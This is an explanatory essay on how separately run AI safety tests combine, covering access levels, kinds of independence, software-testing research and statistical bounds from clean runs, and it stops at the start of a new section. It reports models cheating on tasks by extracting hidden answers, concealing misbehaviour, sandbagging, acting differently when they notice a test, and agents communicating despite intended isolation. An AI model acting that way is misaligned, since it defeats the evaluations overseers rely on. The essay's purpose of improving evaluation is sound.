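# Separately run safety tests for AI models, and what a pass on black-box tests supports

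## Test modules, access levels and the kinds of independence

AI developers test a new model for safety before they release it, usually in parts. One set of tests covers dangerous requests, another covers hacking tasks, and a third puts the model in situations where it could gain something by lying. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published alongside the model, lists separate assessments of safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended) and dangerous capabilities. Some tests only require sending the model text and reading its replies, while others require examining the numbers inside it. Testers can run the two kinds separately, which raises the question of what they can infer from a good result on one kind about how the model would do on the other.

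Passing every test that a developer can run through the public interface would show that nothing is wrong inside a model only if several conditions held. Any internal fault would have to show in the model's outputs on inputs that the testers tried. The model would have to behave the same under test as in use. The graders would have to recognize bad outputs, and the tested version would have to be the one that customers get.

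These conditions do fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July 2026, limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed, and that OpenAI suspended access. With Claude Opus 4.6, the testers themselves declined to draw the manager's conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing. But the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so Apollo did not think its results were much evidence either way, according to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*.

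Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work needed a premise about the model's capacity for deception. Anthropic wrote that it did not believe this capacity was high enough to invalidate the evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and distinguished the claim that the assessment found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals from the claim that the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from an assessment of that kind. METR rated its agreement with the second claim "Uncertain", according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's assessment included work on the model's internals, whereas the manager has only interface tests and so is in a weaker position to rule out deception.

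### What a pass is

A test module is a test or group of tests with its own inputs, procedure and pass rule, which a tester can run without running other modules. A model passes a module when it meets that rule. What we can conclude from a pass is a separate question, and the choice of rule can matter more than the model's behaviour.

METR (2026) had this problem when it tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regards none of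 these figures as robust. If a test module had required a time horizon under 100 hours, the model would have passed or failed on the same transcripts depending on how the scorer treated cheating.

### Four levels of access

Which modules a tester can run depends on the access the developer gives. The usual vocabulary for levels of access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) and relies on four other terms. A model's weights are the numbers that training sets. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output. Gradients measure how much a result would change if a weight or an input changed slightly. Fine-tuning a model means training it further on new examples, which changes its weights.

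| Access | What the tester has | Techniques it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, nothing else | Test sets; hand-written attacks; attacks carried over from another model; automated search without gradients |
| Grey-box | Some internal quantities too, such as token probabilities or some activations | Attacks that use the probabilities of the next piece of text as a guide |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | Gradient-based attacks; attacks on the activations themselves; interpretability (study of the model's internal workings); fine-tuning |
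| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Review of data and methods; tests aimed at gaps in the developer's testing |

Black-, grey- and white-box access are cumulative, so a white-box tester can do everything a black-box tester can. Outside-the-box access is separate from these levels, so a tester may be able to read the whole training set but not query the model, or the reverse. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, where the tester can run any white-box procedure on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. This removes much of the security objection to giving outsiders white-box access.

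The borders between access levels are less settled than they appear in the table. Casper and colleagues count all fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box, and reserve the white-box label for testers who can also choose the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. A practical reason for the difference is that some developers have sold fine-tuning through an interface that never reveals the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues also class access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer, as black-box. This is reasonable because the model outputs it as text, but ordinary users often do not see it in full.

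Outside evaluators have mostly had the level of access in the table's top row. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues reviewed the public evidence and found that external evaluators often had only black-box access, sometimes with the chain of thought, and limited, often unverifiable information about the model. They typically had days rather than weeks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outsiders piloting white-box access on a closed model, though unpublished arrangements may have gone further. For its June 2026 work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR similarly had the final model and a "railfree" version through an interface, the raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's answers to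 a questionnaire.

This has begun to change. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced its first phase of embedded assessments, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors are to see some of what OpenAI's own researchers use, including versions of models saved during training, source code and training data. Goodfire is to analyse model internals, which would be white-box work by outsiders on a closed model if it goes as described, but ITPro adds that the work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access has "very narrow scopes". For now, readers should assume that an outside evaluator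 had only black-box access unless it states otherwise.

### Four example modules

Four modules, with invented numbers, will do for most of the arguments about how results combine.

- Module A sends harmful requests through the interface, say 1,000 of them. The model passes if the graders find no harmful answer.
- Module B is a capability test through the interface, say a set of hacking tasks. The model passes if its score stays below the level that the developer considers dangerous.
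- Module C is a probe for deception. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, in this case from examples of honest and deceptive statements. The model passes if the probe's score stays under a threshold on new transcripts.
- Module D fine-tunes a copy of the model on tasks like those in B and then repeats B. The model passes if its score is still below the dangerous level.

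Module D exists because a low score on Module B has more than one possible explanation, and testers cannot tell from the score alone which is correct. The model may lack the skill. The testers may have done too little elicitation, which means drawing out a capability that a model has but does not show, using better prompts, more attempts, tools or, most intensively, fine-tuning. Or the model may be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose.

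A and C need opposite ends of the access scale. D is white-box on Casper and colleagues' scale, but Charnock and colleagues' scale puts it at grey-box because it uses the tester's own data. A tester may therefore be able to run D even if the developer refuses access to activations. A and B use the same interface but may test different configurations of the model. OpenAI (2026) notes that some cyber evaluations deliberately run with lowered safeguards to measure underlying capability. If a model passes A with safeguards on and B with them off, the two results describe different systems with the same name.

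### Three kinds of independence

When journalists ask whether assessors are "independent", they mean independent of the developer. That kind of independence matters, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complains that OpenAI can choose which of its staff some of the assessors speak to. But even an assessor who is fully independent of the developer has to work out how one module's result bears on another's, and in that context "independent" has three other meanings.

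Operational independence means that a tester can run a module alone, in any order, without changing another module's result. A and B are operationally independent because answering questions does not alter a model's weights. D loses this independence if the tester fine-tunes the only copy of the model, because any later run of A tests a different model. Casper and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Running D on a fresh copy avoids this problem.

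Logical independence means that neither module's verdict entails the other's. Suppose a smaller module consists of the first 100 of module A's 1,000 requests, with the same pass rule. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, and the graders always grade the same answer alike, a pass on A guarantees a pass on the smaller module. The two modules are fully operationally independent, since two teams could run them in either order without ever meeting, but anyone who knows that the model passed A learns nothing from the smaller module. Modules A and C are logically independent, because a model can refuse all 1,000 requests whether or not the probe raises an alarm.

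Statistical independence is about errors. It holds when, given whether the model is safe, one module's error does not make another's more likely. Suppose that A and B each wrongly pass 10 out of every 100 unsafe models. If their errors are statistically independent,

P(both pass | unsafe) = 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01,

and about one unsafe model in 100 gets through both. Now suppose instead that the 10 models that fool A are the same 10 that fool B, because those are the models that notice a test and behave well for it. Then 10 in 100 get through both, and running B after A has caught nothing extra. Nothing about the operation of the modules has changed between the two cases, and neither pass rule forces the other's verdict in either of them. So the fact that modules run separately settles neither what one verdict implies about another nor whether they go wrong together.

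A common cause is a single fact about the model or the test set-up that makes several modules err together. In this example it is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or only internal, that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers measured its effect on the behaviour of OpenAI's model o3 by editing the model's written reasoning. Removing passages about being in an evaluation raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

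Testers can't simply ask the model whether it has noticed that it is being tested, because the question itself suggests a test, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out. Reading the model's activations avoids this problem. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic did this with its model Mythos Preview and found signs of unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. A module like C might therefore avoid a common cause that affects both A and B, but its different kind of access doesn't prove that it does, so this needs to be tested by experiment.

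### Why a fail and a pass are unequal

A fail on A gives the tester a harmful output to show other people. The model produced that text from that input whatever its activations looked like, and a later pass on B, C or D doesn't change that. The graders may have misjudged the text, or the configuration may differ from the one on sale, but a second reader can check both.

A pass on A means that none of the 1,000 inputs tested produced a harmful output. Casper and colleagues state that black-box methods can only show that failures exist, by finding inputs that produce them, and that no finite number of queries guarantees anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Such assumptions can be reasonable, but they have to come from outside the run. With them, a clean run does limit how common failures are, and statistics determines how rare a failure it can rule out.

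B has the same asymmetry, except that a high score there counts as a "fail". A model that breaks into the test server by legitimate means has shown that it can, but one that doesn't may be unable to, may have been badly prompted, or may be sandbagging.

A fail on C or D is less conclusive. The probe is a classifier, so its alarm may be wrong, and a high score after fine-tuning may reflect a hidden skill or one the model has just gained from the fine-tuning. But a pass on a test of internals could in principle be stronger evidence than a pass on A. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. A black-box tester can only look for flattery in conversations. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal representations whether a user had come across as conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its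 answers to the user's apparent politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for this are imperfect.

A clean record can be a reason for more suspicion. METR found open misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, including cheating and concealment, and was somewhat reassured, because faults this easy to find suggest that OpenAI would catch worse ones too. METR writes that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer such faults, since the models could have learned to evade detection. A model would pass module A whether it behaved better or just hid its misbehaviour better. METR thinks traditional pre-deployment testing cannot rule out hidden misbehaviour, because doing so takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

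## What software testing found about tests run in parts

Software engineers were testing programs in separately run parts long before anyone tested language models that way, and they too had to work out how much they could infer about the whole from good results on the parts. Some of what they learned applies unchanged to AI models. The rest depends on having a specification, which states the correct output for each input, and parts with clear boundaries. Ordinary programs often have both, but neural networks, such as language models, have neither.

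### Unit, integration and system tests

In a program that controls a heater, one function might read a sensor and return the room temperature, and another might take a temperature and return "on" or "off" for the heater. A unit test runs one function by itself. For example, a tester gives the second function the number 80 and checks that it returns "off". An integration test checks that the two functions work together. A system test runs the complete program in conditions close to real use, for example by warming the room and seeing whether the heater goes off.

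*Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (Weyuker, 1986) describes the traditional order of testing as "bottom-up". Testers start with the lowest-level modules and combine them into larger pieces until they are testing the entire program. The later stages catch faults that unit tests cannot. In a thermostat program, for example, the programmer of the sensor function might choose Celsius, while the programmer of the deciding function expects Fahrenheit and sets the heater to turn off at 75. Both functions pass their unit tests because each does what its author intended. Together, they leave the heater on in a room at 30 °C (86 °F), because 30 is less than 75.

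Developers build unit tests to run alone so that each result depends only on the unit under test. When a test fails, they know which function to look at. They can also run the tests in any order, or run only those that a change to the program might affect. *Empirically Revisiting the Test Independence Assumption* (Zhang, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) reports that maintainers of one collection of test programs called such independence "test engineering 101".

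Isolating tests from one another takes work. JUnit, a common testing tool for Java programs, lets developers write code to set up before each test and clean up afterward, but it can't ensure that they do this properly. It also runs many tests in a single process, so one test can leave something behind that affects the next. Starting a fresh process for every test would prevent this, but it made test suites 10 to 138 times slower in experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

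### Tests that depend on one another

Researchers mostly assumed that tests do not affect one another. Zhang and colleagues counted 31 papers from 2000 to 2013 on test prioritization, which means reordering a suite so that it finds faults sooner. Twenty-seven of them assumed, explicitly or implicitly, that the order does not change the results. Only one designed its method to account for dependence between tests.

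Zhang and colleagues call a test dependent if its result changes when the suite is run in a different order or only in part. They looked for such tests in the bug reports of five open-source communities (Apache, Eclipse, JBoss, Hibernate and Codehaus). Of the first 450 reports that matched their search terms, 53 concerned dependence, and these described 96 dependent tests. In at least 59 of the 96, the dependence arose from shared static variables, which every test in the same process can read and change. In ten it arose from a shared database, and in four from the file system. Nobody had found any of the 96 by running a suite in its usual order.

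Ninety-four of the tests gave false alarms, failing although the program was fine. In September 2003 a user of Eclipse's graphics toolkit reported that 49 tests failed if she ran any other test before them. The toolkit allows only one display object at a time. Her earlier tests had created one without disposing of it, so the 49 later tests could not create theirs. The toolkit was working as intended, but its developers investigated for more than a month before realising this.

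The remaining two tests hid a real fault in an Apache library for reading typed commands. The library should have set a default value before use, but set it only after a call to a particular reset function. Both tests failed when a developer ran them alone, which would have exposed the fault. In the usual order they passed, because an earlier test had always called the reset function. Users first reported the fault in March 2004, and the developers fixed it three years later, after noticing that the two tests depended on earlier ones.

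The ratio of 94 to 2 probably understates how often dependence between tests hides a fault, because Zhang and colleagues collected tests that people had complained about, and people have no reason to complain about a test that wrongly passes.

They also searched the test suites of four programs directly. They ran the tests in reverse order, in up to 1,000 random orders, each on its own, and in as many ordered pairs as time allowed.

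| Program | Tests written by people | Dependent tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Joda-Time | 3,875 | 6 |
| XML Security | 108 | 4 |
| Crystal | 75 | 18 |
| Synoptic | 118 | 1 |
| Total | 4,176 | 29 |

Dependent tests made up less than 1% of the total but nearly a quarter of Crystal's suite. Random reordering found every dependent test that the other methods found, plus four in Joda-Time that showed up only when three tests ran in a particular order. Trying every pair in Joda-Time's suite would have taken about 15 million runs and 58 days of computing.

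Researchers now have names for the roles tests play in these cases, and *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2025) and *Reduction of Test Re-runs by Prioritizing Potential Order Dependent Flaky Tests* (2025) both use them. A "victim" passes alone but fails after a "polluter" has changed something the two tests share. A "brittle" test fails alone and passes only after a "state-setter" has run. Eclipse's 49 tests were victims. The two Apache tests were brittle, and failure was the correct result when they ran alone.

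METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a related problem in an AI evaluation, where OpenAI's agents worked together on an attack. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, OpenAI had intended to run about 1,200 agents in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Their results were therefore not 1,200 separate observations.

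The risk that one test will change the result of another is smaller for test modules that only send prompts to a model than for tests of agents. An agent works with files, accounts and servers, and whatever one run leaves there can change the result of the next. Testers can apply the same remedy as in software testing, which is to start each run from a fresh copy of everything it can touch and repeat some runs in a different order to see whether the results change.

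### When has a program had enough testing?

Perfect isolation would still leave open how many tests are enough, and of what sort. Edsger Dijkstra claimed in 1972 that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey from 1997, recount an early attempt to escape this limit. In the mid-1970s Goodenough and Gerhart looked for a rule for choosing tests that would have two properties:

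- Any two test sets that satisfy the rule give the same verdict on a program.
- For every error in the program, at least one test set that satisfies the rule reveals it.

If a rule for choosing tests had both properties, passing any one test set it permits would prove a program correct, because an error would make at least one permitted set fail, and if one failed, all would. But researchers soon recognised, following work by Howden in 1976, that no computable rule has both properties.

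Software testing researchers settled for weaker rules, called adequacy criteria, for deciding when a tester may stop. Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement in the program at least once. Branch coverage requires them to take every outcome of every decision, and path coverage requires them to follow every route from the program's start to its end.

Weyuker proposed eight axioms that any criterion for adequate testing should satisfy. She also gave a short proof that "tested enough" must be kept separate from "passed". Suppose a criterion counts a test set as adequate only if the program gives the right output on all of it. Suppose also that adding tests to an adequate set never makes it inadequate, which seems undeniable. If a program has an adequate set but fails on some other input, then adding that input produces a set that must still be adequate, yet the program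 fails on part of it. Because of this contradiction, such a criterion could only approve programs with no errors, and no tester could use it on an ordinary program. Likewise, in AI testing, whether module A's 1,000 requests are an adequate test is a separate question from whether the model refused them.

Her axiom of antiextensionality holds that two programs can compute the same function while a test set that is adequate for one is inadequate for the other. These two functions both double a number:

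```
def double_1(x):
    return x + x

def double_2(x):
    if x > 1000:
        return 2 * x
    return x + x
```

The single test x = 3 executes every statement of the first function, but in the second it misses the line for large numbers. If the author had typed 3 * x on that line by mistake, the program would still pass the test. A tester with only the interface doesn't know which version is behind it, and outputs can reveal this only to a limited extent, even in principle, so the tester can't know whether one test is enough.

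Antidecomposition concerns the step from the whole to a part. A test set can be adequate for a program while the inputs that reach one of its components are inadequate for that component. Weyuker's example is a program that contains a sorting routine but only ever passes it lists that are already in order, as here:

```
def middle_number(n):
    numbers = list(range(n))   # 0, 1, 2, ... in order
    numbers = sort(numbers)
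    return numbers[n // 2]
```

Suppose n can be anything from 1 to 100 and the tester tries all 100 values, which is the most any criterion could require. The sorting routine has still never received an unsorted list, so a routine that returned its input unchanged would have passed every test. Similarly, if an AI product filters out the worst requests before they reach the model, good results for the product reveal little about how the model would treat those requests without the filter.

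Anticomposition concerns the opposite step. Tests can be adequate for each of two parts and inadequate for the program that runs one after the other. Consider a navigation program for a car with 100 km to go:

```
# part P
if parked:
    speed = 0
else:
    speed = 50

# part Q
if show_arrival:
    hours = 100 / speed
else:
    hours = None
```

A tester runs the joined program twice, once with the vehicle parked and the arrival time hidden, and once with the vehicle moving and the arrival time shown. The two runs take both paths through P and both paths through Q, but only two of the four paths through the joined program. The program divides by zero on one of the untested paths, when a driver asks for the arrival time while parked.

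Whether the two runs in the example count as adequate testing depends on the criterion. They achieve full branch coverage of the joined program but still miss the crash. Neither statement coverage nor branch coverage satisfies the anticomposition axiom. Weyuker found that these two criteria, then the most widely used, satisfied only five of her eight axioms.

Weyuker intended her axioms for judging adequacy criteria, but in 1989 Zweben and Gourlay, and Hamlet in a separate paper, questioned whether axioms could provide a useful comparison at all, since hers failed to tell most criteria apart. Her 1988 follow-up, *The evaluation of program-based software test data adequacy criteria*, had already added axioms to rule out unsuitable notions of adequacy. Zhu and colleagues list three: renaming a program's variables should not change which tests are adequate; for every number n there should be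 a program that needs n tests; and an adequate set should execute every statement that can run.

Zhu and colleagues also defend the approach by pointing to its results. One axiom requires every program to have some adequate test set. Criteria that Rapps and Weyuker published in 1985 turned out to violate it, and Frankl and Weyuker redefined them in 1988. In any case, the objection is to using the axioms to rank criteria. It does not justify inferring that the whole is tested because its parts are, because the navigation program is itself a counterexample for path coverage.

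Rosenblum (1997) pointed out in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software* that the axioms establish only that programs of a certain kind exist. They therefore describe the worst case and don't show what usually happens, a limitation that matters more to someone interpreting actual test results. Rosenblum suggested looking at which inputs the larger program can send to a component. The tester sorts the component's possible inputs into groups, for instance one group for each statement that they cause to run. The component has had enough unit testing for use in that program if the tests include an input from every group, counting only inputs that the program can send.

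A test set can be adequate for a component in general but inadequate for the program that uses it, or the reverse. Rosenblum describes a component with four groups of inputs and a test set that covers all four. The larger program can send only one input from the fourth group, and the test set does not include that input, so it is inadequate for this program. In the reverse case, a test set skips only a group that the program never uses, so it is adequate for that program but not in general. Similarly, the 1,000 requests in module A could cover every category of harm on a developer's list without including anything that the users of a particular product would type.

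### When separate checks do support a claim about the whole

Computer scientists have a method for drawing valid conclusions from parts that they check one at a time, called assume-guarantee reasoning. For each part, the checker writes down what the part needs from its surroundings (the assumption) and what it delivers if it gets that (the guarantee). In the usual notation, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ means that in any surroundings where A always holds, part M ensures that G always holds. The simplest form of the rule, for two parts M₁ and M₂ running together, is:

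1. ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A⟩: the part M₁ ensures A whatever its surroundings do.
2. ⟨A⟩ M₂ ⟨G⟩: the part M₂ ensures G wherever A holds.
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G⟩: the two parts together ensure G whatever their surroundings do.

In the heater program, let A be "the reading is the room temperature in Fahrenheit, to within one degree". The deciding function turns the heater off at any reading of 75 or more. If A holds and the room is above 76 °F, the reading is above 75 and the heater is off. So the deciding function guarantees G, "the heater is off whenever the room is above 76 °F", on assumption A. If the sensor function guarantees A, then G holds for the whole program, and nobody needs to run the two functions together to know it. A sensor function that returns Celsius does not guarantee A. The method exposes this mismatch because somebody has to write A down and check the sensor function against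 it, whereas two separate sets of unit tests could leave the unit of measurement unstated.

The conclusion depends on both premises, and each is a claim about every possible input. A checker can sometimes prove such a claim about a short function, but test results only make it more or less probable. If a tester puts a 5% chance on step 1 being false and a 5% chance on step 2 being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 10%, however the two errors are related. With twenty such premises, the bound reaches 100%, which is uninformative.

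Circular arguments need an extra condition. Suppose the sensor is accurate as long as the room stays below 100 °F, and the deciding function keeps the room below 100 °F as long as the sensor is accurate. Both statements could be true of a room at 120 °F with a broken sensor, so they don't prove on their own that the room stays cool. They do prove it if the system starts in a good state and each part's behaviour at any moment depends only on what the other did earlier. The room is then cool enough at the start for an accurate reading, that reading keeps the room cool at the next moment, and the same reasoning applies to every later moment.

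Arguments about AI models often take this form without the notation. A developer may argue that passing module A is good evidence if the model doesn't behave differently under test, and then use a probe such as module C to support that assumption. Under the rule, the probe's result has to establish the same assumption that module A relies on, for the same model and over the same range of inputs. Low deception scores on a set of short conversations, for example, would not establish it for long tasks.

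### Experiments on functional testing, structural testing and code reading

Software researchers have also compared what testers find with and without seeing a program's code. They call black-box testing "functional testing" and white-box testing "structural testing". Lott and Rombach distinguish the two by where the test cases come from, which is mainly the specification for functional testers and the source code for structural testers. In code reading, people study the program without running it.

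"White-box" means less in software testing than it does for AI models. A structural tester uses the source code to choose inputs and to see which statements ran, but still judges whether the program worked by comparing its outputs with the specification, as Zhu and colleagues point out. An AI tester who reads a model's activations is looking for evidence that the outputs may not contain. In software, code reading is closer to this than structural testing is.

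For *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (1978), Glenford Myers had 59 highly experienced professionals test one small PL/I program using seven methods. Walkthroughs and inspections, in which people read the code, were about as effective as the methods that ran the program. Individuals differed enormously, and the kinds of error they detected varied with the method. Pairs of people who tested the program independently and then pooled their findings were the most effective, counting both errors found and cost.

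How much a second tester adds depends on how much the two testers' findings overlap. If a program has 10 errors and each tester finds 4, the pair finds between 4 errors, if their lists are identical, and 8, if the lists have nothing in common. Probability models of combined fault-finding methods start from how often the methods miss the same faults. The success of Myers's pairs implies that their lists differed enough to justify adding the second tester. It doesn't show that the members of a pair need different kinds of access, since two people who use the same method can also notice different things.

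*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) compared different kinds of access more directly. Functional testers grouped inputs that the program should handle alike, then tested examples from each group and values at the edges. Structural testers aimed to execute every statement. Code readers worked out what each small piece of the program did and combined these findings into a description of the whole. Thirty-two professional programmers and 42 advanced students took part, according to the version of the study in a collection by Boehm, Rombach and colleagues (2005). The study measured how many faults each technique found, which classes they belonged to, and how much effort it took to find them.

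*A comparison of software verification techniques*, from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, reports a controlled experiment with the same three techniques. Code reading detected the most errors at the lowest cost, and structural testing was the least effective. The two reports may share participants, so counting them as separate confirmations would be unwise.

The structural testers did worse than the functional testers even though they could see the source code, so more access doesn't always mean better tests. One likely reason is that trying to execute every statement directs attention to the code that exists. If the programmer forgot to handle a case, there is no statement to execute, but a tester working from the specification may well try that case. The navigation program shows another weakness, since the two runs execute every statement and still miss the crash. Seeing the code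 helped more when people read it for its meaning than when they used it as a checklist. These were human testers working on conventional programs decades ago, so the ranking shouldn't be carried over to probes and prompts.

### Where the comparison with neural networks breaks down

Code reading works because programmers write code for other people to read. A language model's weights come from training, and nobody can work out what each one does by reading them, the way the code readers worked out what each piece of a program did.

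The lack of a specification causes trouble earlier, when testers decide what counts as a failure. Weyuker defines a program as correct if its output equals the specified output for every input that the specification covers. Testers can check a sorting routine by machine on a million generated lists, because every list has a definite right answer. Nobody has written a specification that gives the right reply to every message a person might send to a language model, so the testers of module A have to rely on graders, whose judgements about whether a reply is harmful can be wrong.

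Statement coverage is also much less informative for neural networks than for ordinary programs, where different inputs cause different statements to run. The code that runs a neural network carries out largely the same operations for every input, only with different numbers. A single prompt can therefore execute nearly all of the code, but one prompt is not enough to test the model.

The model also doesn't divide into units with separate jobs. It has layers, and a researcher can feed numbers into one layer and record the output. But no one specified what that layer should deliver to the next, so there is no A or G to check it against. An input filter, a model, an output filter and the tools that an agent may use, however, are separate parts with boundaries that engineers designed, so the findings on integration testing and assume-guarantee reasoning apply to them directly.

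Each of modules A to D runs the whole model, or in D's case a fine-tuned copy. A module therefore resembles a system test that covers only some of the inputs, rather than a unit test, which covers one part of the system. The model has no separately tested pieces that could be joined incorrectly, so that concern from the software literature doesn't apply.

The crash in the navigation program needed both a parked car and a request for the arrival time, and each run had only one of them. A model's failures can also depend on combinations of conditions. Suppose there are ten kinds of harmful request and ten settings, such as an ordinary chat, a long coding task or a document that an agent has to summarise. One module tries all ten kinds of request in ordinary chat, and another tries one of those kinds in all ten settings. Together they cover 19 of the 100 combinations. A pass on both supports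 a claim about the other 81 only on the assumption that the setting doesn't affect how the model treats a request, and neither module tests that assumption for the other nine kinds.

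## How much a clean run of black-box tests says about rare failures

A pass on module A means that a model gave no harmful answers to 1,000 requests. A model that answers one request in 1,000 harmfully could still pass. Its chance of a harmless answer is 0.999 each time, so its chance of giving 1,000 in a row is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

### The rule of three

If a model fails with probability p on each request, and its answers don't affect one another, it gets through n requests without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can use this to work backwards from a clean run to the failure rates that would make such a run surprising. By the usual convention, a result is surprising if its chance was 5% or less. The dividing line is the p for which

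(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a model has no failures in n trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. That limit is 0.3% after 1,000 clean trials and 0.1% after 3,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 4,600 clean trials.

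The 95% means that if the true failure rate were 0.1% or higher, at most one in 20 runs of 3,000 tests would show no failures. It is not the probability that this model's rate is below 0.1%, which also depends on which rates were plausible before the test.

Medical researchers use the rule when no patient in a trial had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which covers drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups. The upper limit is much looser for a subgroup because it is smaller. If 50 of module A's 1,000 requests concern weapons, a clean run supports an upper limit of only about 6% on the failure rate for weapons requests.

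*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies an exact version of this calculation to a model's answers to a single prompt. It splits the permitted error between the two ends of the interval, so after a clean run of n answers, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from zero to about 3.7/n. A clean run therefore can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails very rarely.

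### What the rule assumes about the requests

The limit applies to requests drawn the same way as the test requests. Suppose a model fails on 5% of long coding tasks and on nothing else. If these tasks make up 1% of the test, the failure rate in the test is 0.05%, and a run of 3,000 trials comes out clean about 22% of the time. After a clean run, the tester reports a failure rate below 0.1%, which is correct for that mix of requests. But if long coding tasks make up 20% of customers' requests, the model fails on 1% of those customers' requests, ten times the reported limit.

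Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, gave the same warning about conventional programs. They wrote that test cases had to be statistically representative of use, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. Module A takes its requests from a developer's list of harmful ones, not from a sample of ordinary use, so a pass supports an upper bound on the failure rate only for requests like those.

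Test results also depend on the model's settings. Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to the same prompt from the same model at two temperatures. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. A clean run at the lower setting would have been weak evidence about a product that used the higher one.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that for a given failure rate, the result of one trial doesn't change the chance of failure in another. Suppose testers write 300 requests and make ten versions of each by changing a name or a date. If the model always treats all ten versions alike, the testers have in effect run 300 trials rather than 3,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%.

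Finally, the trials all have to test the same unchanged model. If a developer retrains a model after a failure, the clean trials from before the change tested a different model. A clean rerun of the old requests is also poor evidence if the developer used them in retraining, because the model may have learned to handle those requests but not others like them.

### What happens when the grader makes mistakes

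A failure appears in the results only if the model produces a harmful output and the grader recognises it. If the grader misses 20% of harmful outputs, testers see failures at a rate of 0.8p. After 3,000 clean trials they can limit 0.8p to 0.1%, so the limit on p is

0.1% / 0.8 = 0.125%.

Bringing the limit back down to 0.1% takes 3,750 trials. A grader that misses half of all harmful outputs doubles the limit to 0.2%, and one that misses 90% raises it to 1%.

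This correction works only if testers know the miss rate. To measure it, they need outputs already known to be harmful, and a model that rarely fails produces few of them. They can take examples from other models, but the grader may miss those more or less often.

What a clean run shows also depends on which harmful outputs the grader misses. A grader might flag every set of bomb-making instructions but miss every security hole in long pieces of code. If one in five of the harmful outputs used to check the grader were long pieces of insecure code, its overall miss rate would be only 20%, but a clean run would place no limit on how often the model writes such code.

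*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to check how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects when it reports none, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The rule of three deals only with the number of patients. Nazeri and colleagues' more exact mathematics also doesn't account for how well harm was detected, because it defines harm as whatever the grader labels harmful. The grader can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, and the proofs hold even if it is inaccurate.

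### One answer per request

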